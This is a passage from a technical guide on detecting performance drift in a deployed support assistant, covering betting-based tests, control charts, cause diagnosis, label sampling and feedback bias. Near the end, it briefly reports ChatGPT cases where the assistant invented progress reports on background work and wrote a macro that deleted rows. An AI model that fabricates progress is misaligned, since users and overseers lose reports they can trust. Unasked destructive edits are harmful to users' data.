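In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on images they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with zigzags, with the tolerance set at ten points. Only moving the digits raised an alarm consistently, although it looks to a person like the mildest of the three changes. The open-source library MAPIE now includes the rule, so a team doesn't have to program the bounds itself.

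### Betting against the old error rate

Many newer methods replace the two bounds with a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the assistant's error rate is higher than 10%. If the rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. So if the wealth grows large, the rate is probably higher than 10%.

For the support company, the bet compares an old error rate of 10% with a suspected rate of 17.5%. After each labelled reply, the team multiplies the wealth by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rates give to the result:

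- wrong answer: 0.175 / 0.10 = 1.75
- right answer: 0.825 / 0.90 = 0.917

At a true error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.75 + 0.90 × 0.917 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three errors in the first ten replies would raise the wealth to 2.9, and one error in ten would lower it to 0.8.

The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which is 1/α for α = 5%. If the wealth in a fair game had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the gambler could play until it did and then stop. The gambler would then end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1. This is the idea behind Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that many of these methods rely on.

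The speed of detection depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. If errors really run at 17.5%, it is:

0.175 × ln 1.75 + 0.825 × ln 0.917 = 0.026

Since ln 20 is 3.00, the alarm takes on average about 3.00 / 0.026 = 115 labels, or a little over a day's labelling. The standard deviation is roughly 100 labels, so some alarms would take several days. If errors run at 14.5%, as they did before the policy change, the average logarithm is 0.0067 and the alarm takes about 440 labels.

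Part of that delay comes from betting on the wrong rate. A bet designed for 14.5% would need about 300 labels. The bet designed for 17.5% even tends to lose money when the true rate is below 13.5%, so it could miss a rise to 13% altogether. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid fixing the suspected rate in advance. They write the multiplier as:

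1 + b × (e − r)

Here e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, r is the highest acceptable error rate, and b is the size of the bet. Setting r = 0.10 and b = 0.83 gives the same 1.75 and 0.917 as before. The method calculates b from the average and variance of past results, and sets it to 0 while the average is below r. The guarantee holds as long as b depends only on past results.

### When the baseline is also an estimate

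The calculation treats the old error rate of 10% as exact, but the company estimated it from 1,000 questions. If the true rate had been 12% all along, the bet against 10% would favour the gambler, and the chance of an eventual false alarm would be at least 24% instead of at most 5%.

To allow for this, the company can bet against the upper bound of 12% and raise the alarm level to 40, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the baseline. It may also want to add the tolerance of three points. The table shows the average number of labels then needed to raise an alarm if the true error rate is 17.5%.

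| Error rate the company bets against | Alarm level | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, treated as exact | 20 | 115 |
| 12%, upper bound on the baseline | 40 | 290 |
| 13%, exact baseline plus tolerance | 20 | 365 |
| 15%, upper bound plus tolerance | 40 | 1,570 |

The test in the last row is the most careful, but it takes more than two weeks at 100 labels a day. It would also fail to flag an error rate of 14.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points above the estimated baseline and well outside the intended tolerance. A better baseline would reduce both problems. If the company had tested the assistant on 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the upper bound would be about 10.6% and the alarm would take about 610 labels. The company would need to collect the extra baseline labels only once, but would benefit from a faster alarm every time the assistant got worse.

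### Late failures and small groups

None of these guarantees limits the chance of missing a harmful shift. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy all of them. Timans and colleagues prove that their test will eventually raise an alarm if the error rate goes above the limit and stays there, but the alarm could take a long time, and a fault that lasts only 50 labels will often end before it.

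A running average also reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the assistant has an error rate of 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 17.5%. With a tolerance of three points, the true running average doesn't pass 13% for another 67 days. More labels wouldn't shorten the wait, because the true average is below 13% until then. If the jump had come after ten days, the wait would have been just under seven days.

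Timans and colleagues therefore test the current error rate instead of the average since the start. But a long period without a shift can still delay detection, because the wealth from the bet shrinks during it. After 1,000 labels at an error rate of 10%, the wealth from the fixed bet has typically fallen to about two ten-billionths of its starting value. It has to recover from there, so a jump to 17.5% takes about 970 labels to detect instead of 115. In Timans and colleagues' worst-case formula, the delay also grows with the time before the shift, and it shrinks as the bet or the violation gets larger. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay likewise falls as the rise in error grows.

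One remedy is to use only recent results. Timans and colleagues tried this with sliding windows and found that shorter windows reacted faster but made false alarms more likely. They tested their method on photographs with a growing share of outliers, satellite images from later years than the training data, and records from a ship's turbine as it slowly deteriorated. Their method had the shortest delays of those with a false alarm guarantee. The plain running average, which makes no allowance for sampling error, sometimes raised alarms too early.

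A small group's failure can go undetected in the overall error rate, however long monitoring continues. Suppose the company had started monitoring after the mix changed, with a baseline error rate of 14.5%. The new cancellation policy would then raise the overall rate by exactly three points, to 17.5%. With a tolerance of three points, this wouldn't count as a harmful shift, even though wrong answers to cancellation queries had quadrupled.

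A separate bet on cancellations would detect the problem in about a day. Testing an error rate of 10% against 40% multiplies the wealth by 4 for each error and by 0.67 for each correct answer, so the alarm takes about ten labelled cancellations. A daily sample of 100 random labels includes about that many.

The company could run such a bet for each of ten groups, but the chance of at least one false alarm would then be higher than 5%. Dividing the 5% among the groups raises each alarm level from 20 to 200. The cancellation alarm would still need only about 17 labels, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the alarm level. Monitoring groups separately therefore requires few extra labels when a failure is severe. A small rise in a small group remains hard to detect because the group's labels arrive slowly.

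### Monitoring without new labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the two-bound rule to cases where labels arrive late or never. The method trains a second model on old labelled data to predict the size of the deployed model's errors. These predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank most high-error cases above low-error ones. The monitor measures the share of new cases with predicted errors above a threshold, subtracts an allowance for cases wrongly placed there, and raises an alarm if the remaining share has risen too far.

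The false alarm guarantee now depends on wrongly flagged cases being no more common in use than in the old data. In tests on tabular data with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

The results on natural shifts were weaker. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income in each US state from 2014 census data and applied them to other states and later years. Only 2% of their method's alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 records after the shift began. Like the other label-free methods, it also can't detect the new cancellation policy.

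*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled inputs. Such a model may cope with a shift for a while and then fail badly. The method uses the deployed model's own uncertainty instead of training a second model, and resets the threshold after each adjustment by running the adjusted model on 1,000 old labelled examples.

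On severely degraded photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on undegraded photographs or on a gradual shift that remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into assigning every image to the same class. But for methods that adjust only a model's last layer, uncertainty barely separated good predictions from bad ones, and the alarm failed even under a severe shift. Measuring how far each image lay from the nearest class worked better.

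The guarantee rests on an assumption similar to the one Amoukou and colleagues make, and a team can check it only with labels. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption usually held, apart from slight early violations and a lasting one when a model that didn't adapt faced severe shift. They acknowledge that detection delays may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm.

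### Combining a few labels with a model judge

The support company can avoid these assumptions by labeling some replies. Zhang and colleagues combine the two-bound rule with prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's error count with human labels. At each step the monitor receives a few human labels and many more machine grades. The false alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the weight given to its grades depends only on earlier steps.

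In their language-model experiment, a small model answered questions from several benchmarks, including medical exams and tests of common sense. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the rule using labels alone at about step 530.

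The judge therefore shortened the delay by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. Better judges helped more. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five judges, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. In an image experiment where the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and labels alone at about step 800, while a label-free method never raised one.

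These experiments allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25%, which many companies would find too high. A 5% limit would lengthen the delays. A judge can also slow detection, because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1 and the bounds have to allow for this wider range. The judge helps only if it reduces the random variation enough to offset this.

### Separating a change in inputs from a change in answers

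An alarm on the error rate doesn't show what kind of shift caused it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, run two bets at once to find out. The main one works as follows:

1. Give each newly labelled example a score for how far the model's prediction was from the right answer.
2. Calculate the share of old examples with higher scores, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
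3. Bet that they are not spread evenly, and raise an alarm if the wealth grows large enough.

The second bet uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the method starts weighting the old examples to resemble the new inputs, so a mild input shift no longer makes the main bet profitable. If the main bet still raises an alarm, the new inputs are probably too unlike the old ones for weighting to work. If the main bet raises an alarm and the second bet has not detected a shift, the likely cause is concept shift.

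Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. When more young adults arrive, whose risk is easy to predict, the method adapts without raising an alarm. When the patients are much older than those in the training data, it raises an alarm and attributes the shift to the inputs. When a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, it raises an alarm and attributes the shift to a change in the answers. The support assistant's cancellation policy would belong with the last case.

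This is more informative than a single alarm, but the main bet doesn't include a tolerance for lost accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas had tested the older, unweighted form of this bet and found it behaved similarly under a slow harmless shift and a slow harmful one. The evidence could also fade as the new data became normal. Prinster and colleagues reply that tests which track the error rate directly tend to detect harm more slowly. Their guarantee depends on the weights being right, and they had to correct the theory after omitting a necessary assumption. A team could reasonably use the two-bound rule or a bet on the error rate to decide whether to act, and use the pair of bets in *WATCH* as a clue to where to look.

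### When a simple control chart is enough

Factories have used control charts to monitor error rates for about a century. A basic chart plots each day's error rate and raises an alarm when it goes more than three standard errors above the usual level. The support company has 100 labels a day and a usual error rate of 10%, so the standard error is three percentage points and the limit is 19%. The table shows how this chart would perform.

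| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 500 days |
| 14.5% | 8% | 12 days |
| 17.5% | 29% | 3.4 days |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 1 day |

The chart has about a 50% chance of raising a false alarm over a year, and that chance approaches 100% if the chart runs for long enough. The usual measure of how often it raises false alarms is the average run length, the average time to a false alarm, which here is more than a year. The chart also starts afresh each day, so a long quiet period doesn't delay an alarm.

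A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small, lasting rises because it adds up evidence from day to day. The company can make one from its bet by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Quiet periods then can't shrink the wealth and delay the alarm, as the 1,000 quiet labels did, but the company loses the guarantee for the whole run. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the equivalent procedure of starting a new test at every observation, and cite Gary Lorden's 1971 result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/α observations. With an alarm level of 10,000, the support company would average at least 10,000 labels, or 100 days, between false alarms. It would detect a jump to 17.5% in about 350 labels, even if the jump came after a year.

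One of these charts is enough for many teams. The charts work well when labels arrive in regular batches, the baseline is well measured, and a false alarm only means an hour of reading replies. Schirmer and colleagues suggest aiming for a long average run length where late detection is the greater danger. An anytime-valid test is worth its extra delay when an alarm would take the assistant offline or start an expensive retraining, or when the team checks at irregular times and uses the results to decide whether to collect more labels.

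Both approaches fail if the labelled replies aren't a fair sample of the traffic. If reviewers label mainly replies that customers complained about, the measured error rate will rise above the baseline immediately and cause a false alarm, despite the method's guarantee. The two-bound rule and the basic chart also treat results as independent, so the company should label only one reply from each sampled conversation. To estimate the error rate per reply, it should weight each result by the conversation's length.

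## Finding the cause and collecting new data

After an alarm, the support company knows that its assistant's error rate has risen, but not why. If a web form is broken, an engineer has to repair it, but if the cancellation policy has changed, someone has to rewrite the assistant's instructions and the answer key. Only some causes require many new labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that statistical drift tests often reveal little about the cause of a change, and that staff may ignore poorly explained alerts.

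### Five checks after an alarm

It makes sense to begin with checks that take minutes and whose results could invalidate the later ones.

| Possible cause | Records that settle it | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipeline | Empty values in each field, query lengths, tool errors, daily test queries | A field changes abruptly at a software update |
| Changed system version | Model, prompt and tool versions for each reply | The old version still answers the same stored queries correctly |
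| Changed mix | Category counts, labeller version, sampling probabilities, old scores by category | Reweighting the old scores to the new mix reproduces the fall |
| Changed right answers | Log of policy changes, new labels under the current policy | Replies that used to be right are now wrong |
| Changed grader | Judge version and instructions, scores on a fixed set of old replies | The same old replies get different scores |

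Checking starts with the pipeline because a fault there distorts the records that the other checks use. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly got worse when the data management software changed. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers solved the problem by modifying the model's inputs, a solution they would not have found by collecting data about new kinds of patients.

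To test whether a new system version caused the shift, the team can compare versions that ran on the same days. If the versions never overlapped, the team can rerun stored queries on the old one, using the tool results in the original records. Comparing products can also narrow down the cause. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, was unaffected, which left the products built on it as the possible source.

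Reweighting the assistant's old category scores is enough to account for the change in mix, which explains 4.5 of the 7.5 lost points. A team that stopped there would have missed the cancellation policy.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) also tests causes in a fixed order, for models that predict credit risk. It checks whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether input shift does, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself. But the rest also includes every fault nobody looked for. The support company should therefore look for direct evidence that the right answers changed. According to its policy log, partial refunds ended on 10 November. Reviewers could label 50 cancellation replies from the week before that date and 50 from the week after, judging each by the policy in force when it was sent. They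 would find about 5 errors in the first group and 20 in the second.

If a model judge raised the alarm, the team should check the judge first by rescoring some old replies, which takes minutes. Human records can change too. The supplement cites a study of US hospitals in which new billing codes and payment rules doubled the recorded cases of non-severe sepsis, effectively overnight, and raised recorded severe cases 2.8-fold. A hospital using billing codes as labels could have concluded that its model had begun to miss patients, although neither the patients nor the model had changed.

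When several causes operate at once, the share of the loss assigned to each depends on the order of the calculation. The review describes a method that maps how the outside world, the model and its subsystems affect one another, then divides the change among them using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. For the assistant's two causes, the Shapley values are 3.75 points each, the same as in Kitagawa's two-part version. Singh and colleagues test whether a shift in particular variables would account for the loss in every subgroup. The variables they identify are only candidates, so a human expert then has to verify the actual cause.

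### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the committee that governs clinical AI at the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used Epic Systems model that warned staff of possible sepsis. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the model was raising spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

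The first signal came from nurses, who reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later compared patient and alert numbers from the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

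Cancelled operations explain part of that increase, because the patients who stayed away were relatively healthy. But even if none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share only to 14% (953 / 6,634). The remaining patients must also have been sicker or had different illnesses.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the type of shift remains uncertain. The model may have been working as designed on a new mix of patients, if sepsis really was more common among those who remained. Or it may have been mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis, in which case the correct prediction for the same readings had changed. Reviewing a random sample of the alerts, from patients with and without COVID-19, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

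The hospital could reasonably pause the alerts before it knew the cause. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched, and that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts with bacterial sepsis in mind. They also note that earlier warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes, which reduced the likely harm from a pause. Switching off a system with proven benefits would be harder to justify on the same evidence.

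*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It found large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and recommends that each hospital validate the updated model on its own patients.

### Writing the triggers in advance

The Michigan committee already had the authority to stop the model. A company that hasn't assigned that authority in advance may spend the first days after an alarm deciding who is allowed to act. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that starts from a mandate to take specific actions when a system fails. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes blameless reviews of clinical AI errors and near misses, each ending with a corrective action,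 an accountable owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan.

A trigger is a rule, written in advance, for which finding starts which action. The support company might use the following triggers. The thresholds are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Action | Threshold | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | The mix has changed by more than chance, but reweighted old scores fall by less than 1 point | Monitoring engineer | Next weekly review |
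| Label a small random sample of 200 replies | Reweighted scores fall by at least 1 point, complaints in a category double, or a new topic reaches 1% of queries | Support quality lead | Two working days |
| Commission new data | Labels confirm a harmful shift, or accuracy is known only to within ±10 points or worse in a category with at least 10% of traffic | Evaluation lead | Two weeks |
| Restrict the system | The alarm for billing or cancellations sounds, and at least 25% of its labelled replies are wrong | Product manager on call | Four hours |

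The change in traffic mix lowers the reweighted score by 4.5 points, so the company collects a labelled sample. The "other" category has grown to 20% of traffic, and the company knows its accuracy only to within 13 points, so that category needs new data too. For cancellations, 40% of replies are wrong, which meets the threshold for restriction.

The deadlines depend on how much harm a delay causes. The new policy adds 3,000 wrong cancellation replies each day the company does nothing, whereas a poorly measured category does no additional harm by itself. Restriction also needs preparation. Handing all 10,000 daily cancellation queries to staff, at five minutes each, would take 833 staff hours a day. A fixed reply with a link to the current policy is more realistic, but someone has to write it before the alarm.

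The company also needs a rule for ending the restriction. It could have the repaired assistant draft cancellation replies without sending them, and lift the restriction once reviewers find that the error rate on 100 drafts is back to about 10%. Finlayson and colleagues recommend the same kind of silent trial when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting.

### Schedule, size, harm or a new topic

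A calendar-based trigger is the easiest to run, and it works even if every detector has failed. But it can be slow. If the company labels a large sample on the first of each month, it won't find the 10 November policy change until 1 December, after 21 days and 63,000 additional wrong answers. In months when little changes, most of those labels will confirm what the company already knew.

The size of a shift can be measured daily without labels. It is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't measure harm, so it is a poor basis for expensive action. Estimated harm is a better basis, though a full estimate requires new labels.

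Neither approach works well for a new topic. Suppose 2% of queries concern a product launched last week and the assistant gets all of them wrong. Users then receive 2,000 wrong answers a day, yet overall accuracy falls by less than two points, within the company's tolerance of three. The evaluation set contains no such queries, so the company has no old score to reweight. It therefore needs a separate, low-threshold trigger for new topics, but labelling a small sample is enough as a first response.

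SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, adds a trigger that starts retraining once enough new labelled examples have accumulated. This makes planning easier, but the examples may accumulate because a filter flags many unusual but harmless cases. The catalogue also recommends checking new data for missing fields, duplicates and inconsistent labels before using it.

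Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, give specific thresholds. Their system groups conversations by topic, using an algorithm that leaves isolated conversations ungrouped as "noise", and has three rules:

- If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current topic mix and the previous one exceeds 0.05, the system groups the conversations again.
- If the evidence that a topic's quality has changed reaches a Bayes factor above 10, it raises an alert for that topic.
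- If the share of noise keeps rising, it groups the conversations more finely, since they may belong to a new topic.

Morandi and Viswanathan leave it to future work to measure how often these rules catch real changes or raise false alarms in production. The support assistant example shows why such measurements matter. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the square of the distance used earlier. Between the evaluation mix and the live mix, it is 0.062 with base-2 logarithms, above the threshold, but 0.043 with natural logarithms, below it. If the same change took ten equal monthly steps, the month-to-month divergence would be only about 0.001.

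A Bayes factor compares how well two explanations predict the data. Here, the explanations are that both periods share one success rate or that each has its own. Suppose reviewers found 10 errors in 100 cancellation replies last month. If they now find 4 errors in 10 replies, the factor is about 5 in favour of separate rates, assuming that all success rates were equally likely beforehand. If they find 8 errors in 20, it is about 28. With ten labelled replies a day, the rule would therefore detect the change on about the second day. But Morandi and Viswanathan apply the rule to user feedback, where a change in who responds can look like a change in quality.

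The noise rule may be the least sensitive. In the paper's experiment, the algorithm classed 49% of prompts as noise. If a new topic took up 2% of traffic and all of it was classed as noise, the noise share would rise by only one percentage point.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating any such thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters and significant shifts.

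### How much data to collect

The evaluation set has 1,000 questions, of which 50 belong to "other". The assistant gets 70% of those right. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.127, or about ±13 points

This was tolerable when "other" made up 5% of the questions, because it added only about ±0.6 points of uncertainty to the overall score. At 20% of traffic it adds ±2.5 points. To reduce the margin within the category to ±5 points, the company needs:

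n = 1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² = 323

It already has 50, so it needs 273 more. If it draws them from queries that the labeller has put in "other", it needs 273 labels, which take about 23 hours at five minutes each. If it draws them from all live traffic, only one query in five will be useful, so it needs about 1,365 labels, which take 114 hours. That still leaves a roughly 50% chance of falling a little short. About 1,490 labels would give it a 95% chance of getting enough.

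The larger sample has other uses, since it includes about 137 cancellations and is large enough to estimate overall accuracy to within ±2 points. If the company already labels 100 random replies a day, about 20 of them will be to "other" queries, so it can get the 273 by waiting two weeks.

All these figures assume that the old 50 questions still represent the category. If many "other" queries now concern a new product, combining old and new questions gives a precise estimate for a mix of queries that the system no longer receives. The company would then need 323 new labels from the category, or about 1,615 if it samples from live traffic as a whole. If accuracy turns out to be 50% rather than 70%, the same margin requires 385 labels. Narrowing the margin from ±5 to ±2.5 points would require four times as many labels, which is rarely worth it for a single category.

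### Random and stratified samples

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and draws a chosen number of replies from each. To estimate overall accuracy, the team weights each group's result by its share of traffic, as in the assistant's original score table.

The table compares four ways for the support company to use 400 labels on its current traffic. Neyman allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. A group whose replies are almost all right therefore gets fewer labels.

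| Method | Cancellations labelled | Margin, overall | Margin, cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 40 | ±3.7 | ±15 |
| Stratified, same shares as traffic | 40 | ±3.6 | ±15 |
| Stratified, 100 from each category | 100 | ±3.7 | ±10 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 56 | ±3.4 | ±13 |

Stratification saves only a little labeling when estimating overall accuracy. Random sampling would need about 475 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Stratification is more useful for learning about a small category, and taking 100 replies from each category does this with almost no loss of overall precision.

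Neyman allocation requires an estimate of each group's accuracy before anyone has labelled it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets this estimate from a smaller model that answers every question ten times. The method groups questions by how much their answers vary in meaning, then uses the agreement among those answers to decide how many labels each group gets. On four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision (for example, 144 instead of 200). The tests used questions whose answers software could check, so the savings on free-form support replies may be smaller.

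### Choosing the doubtful replies

If a company mostly labels the replies that seem likely to be wrong, the error rate in its sample will be higher than the assistant's true error rate. Suppose a quarter of the assistant's replies are classed as doubtful based on a confidence score, and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. The true error rate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%. If the company labels 300 doubtful replies and 100 others, it would find about 120 + 10 = 130 errors, or 32.5% of the sample.

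If nobody corrects for the selection, the error rate appears to be 130 / 400 = 32.5%. Managers might then shut down an assistant that is actually right 82.5% of the time. If next month's sample contains 200 replies of each kind, the apparent rate falls to 25% even though the assistant has not improved.

Weighting undoes the selection, as it did for the unevenly sampled log. Here each weight is the group's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. Doubtful replies get 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and the others get 0.75 / 0.25 = 3:

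error rate = (120 × 1/3 + 10 × 3) / 400 = 17.5%

The weighted estimate is right on average, but its margin of error is ±4.6 points, wider than the ±3.7 of a random sample. The margin is wider because the company labelled only 100 apparently safe replies, and each error among them counts nine times as much as one among the doubtful replies. Labelling 141 doubtful and 259 apparently safe replies would reduce the margin to ±3.4 points, but reviewers would find about 82 errors instead of 130. The sample that finds more errors therefore measures the error rate less precisely.

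Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed a general method for choosing test examples one at a time. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each unlabelled example. The method makes the chance of selection proportional to that prediction, with a minimum chance for every example so that no weight becomes enormous. With M labels from a pool of N examples, and q the probability of choosing the m-th example from those left, its weight is:

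v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

The estimated error is the average of the measured errors, each multiplied by its weight v. When examples are selected purely at random, the selection probability q equals 1 / (N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. An example with a higher chance of selection gets a lower weight. Leaving out the weights made the tested models look worse than they were, as in the invented example.

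On two simpler image collections, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision, and on a harder one it needed about half as many. It depended on a good surrogate, the model that guides which examples to label. When Kossen and colleagues used an ordinary image classifier's own uncertainty as the guide, the method did worse than random sampling, probably because the classifier was confident about many of its mistakes. A group of separately trained models worked better because they didn't all make the same mistakes.

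The evidence for language models is mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used small models to choose test examples for models up to ten times larger. On text classification, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50%. The method did badly on one combination of models and data, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. They also provide a way to estimate the margin of error from a single run, but intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time.

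Liu and colleagues found that the same weighting did not beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers. If the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, that question had a small chance of selection and a huge weight if selected. They therefore used groups in which every question has the same chance of selection.

Choosing replies by the support assistant's uncertainty would also pick few of its wrong cancellation replies, since its confidence didn't change when the policy did. A random or stratified sample is safer until the company knows where the errors are. The company can add replies the assistant was unsure about to find more errors, provided it records how each reply in the sample was selected.

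### What complaints can and cannot measure

Complaints cost nothing to collect and can reveal faults that no test covers, but the users who complain are an unusual group. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a production system where 34% of answers were good according to user feedback, compared with an estimated 83% after correction. The 83% estimate comes from an earlier publication by Morandi and a co-author and is not based on labels from a random sample.

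Suppose 2% of the support assistant's customers click thumbs-up after a right answer and 10% click thumbs-down after a wrong one. If 82,500 of its 100,000 daily answers are right and 17,500 are wrong, the company receives 1,650 positive and 1,750 negative ratings. Only 49% of the ratings are positive, although 82.5% of the answers are right.

If the company knows that dissatisfied customers are κ times as likely to respond, it can correct the figure:

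accuracy = positive / (positive + negative / κ)

With κ = 5, this gives 1,650 / (1,650 + 350) = 82.5%. But the ratings alone don't determine κ. If everyone responded at the same rate of 3.4%, an assistant with 49% accuracy would produce the same counts. Using κ = 2.5 would give 70%, and κ = 10 would give 90%.

Morandi and Viswanathan demonstrated this problem on 10,232 model answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They hid the scores and simulated users who responded at different rates. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the raw feedback gave an estimate of 26%. Correcting for different response rates between topics raised the estimate to 38%, which was still too low because dissatisfied users were also more likely to respond within each topic.

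The paper's best method adds rough prior knowledge of how often people respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. It gave an estimate of 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, but it was too wide to detect a fall of a few points. The prior for satisfied users' response rate was also centred on 7%, the average used in the simulation, so a company with a worse guess should expect a larger error.

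The support company can measure accuracy directly by labelling a few hundred random replies, including those without ratings. It can then calculate κ from the ratings and use it for a while to track changes between labelled samples. It has to recalculate κ when it redesigns the rating buttons, since that may change who uses them.

This correction still works only if customers recognise a wrong answer. After the policy change, the assistant promises refunds that the company will not pay, and customers may well click thumbs-up. If engineers fix the assistant, customers will complain more about its correct refusals, so feedback on cancellations could get worse even though the answers have improved.

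The text of a conversation can provide clues when people don't use the rating buttons. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether the assistant had done something wrong. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, the user made an ambiguous request and the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, which became apparent only when the user ran it and complained.

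If violations are twice as likely when the user's mood worsens, mood is useful for choosing which conversations to read, but most violations will be elsewhere unless bad moods are common. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. The judges may also be stricter when the user is upset. An assistant trained to keep customers happy might learn to promise refunds, but OpenAI uses sentiment only to decide which conversations to inspect, not as a target for its models.

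Complaints are also hard to interpret when there are only a few. In August 2025, the first reports of worse answers from Claude looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began investigating only late that month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. A complaint that includes the conversation may therefore be one of the few cases engineers can examine in full. The support company could use such cases to identify a fault, then label a random sample from the same category to estimate how many customers the fault affects.

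## Updating the evaluation set and checking it against production

The support company now knows that its evaluation set has too many billing questions, too few "other" questions and the old cancellation answers. As a result, the assistant still scores 90% on the set but answers 82.5% of live queries correctly. There are four main ways to update the set.

| Method | What the team needs | Main weakness |
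|---|---|---|
| Reweight old questions | Category counts from live traffic | Can't cover new topics or changed answers |
| Add labelled live queries | Raw text and reviewers' time | Slow, especially for rare topics |
| Generate synthetic queries | A description of the traffic and a language model | The queries may be easier or harder than real ones |
| Replay live conversations | Raw text and a realistic copy of the assistant's tools | Somebody has to grade every new reply |

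### Reweighting old questions and adding new ones

As with the doubtful replies, each question's weight is its category's share of live traffic divided by its share of the set. A billing question gets 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and an "other" question gets 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. The weighted score is again 85.5%. This takes minutes, but 50 "other" questions now determine a fifth of the result. With q for a category's live share, a for its accuracy and n for its number of questions, the 95% margin of error is:

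margin = 1.96 × √( Σ q² × a × (1 − a) / n )

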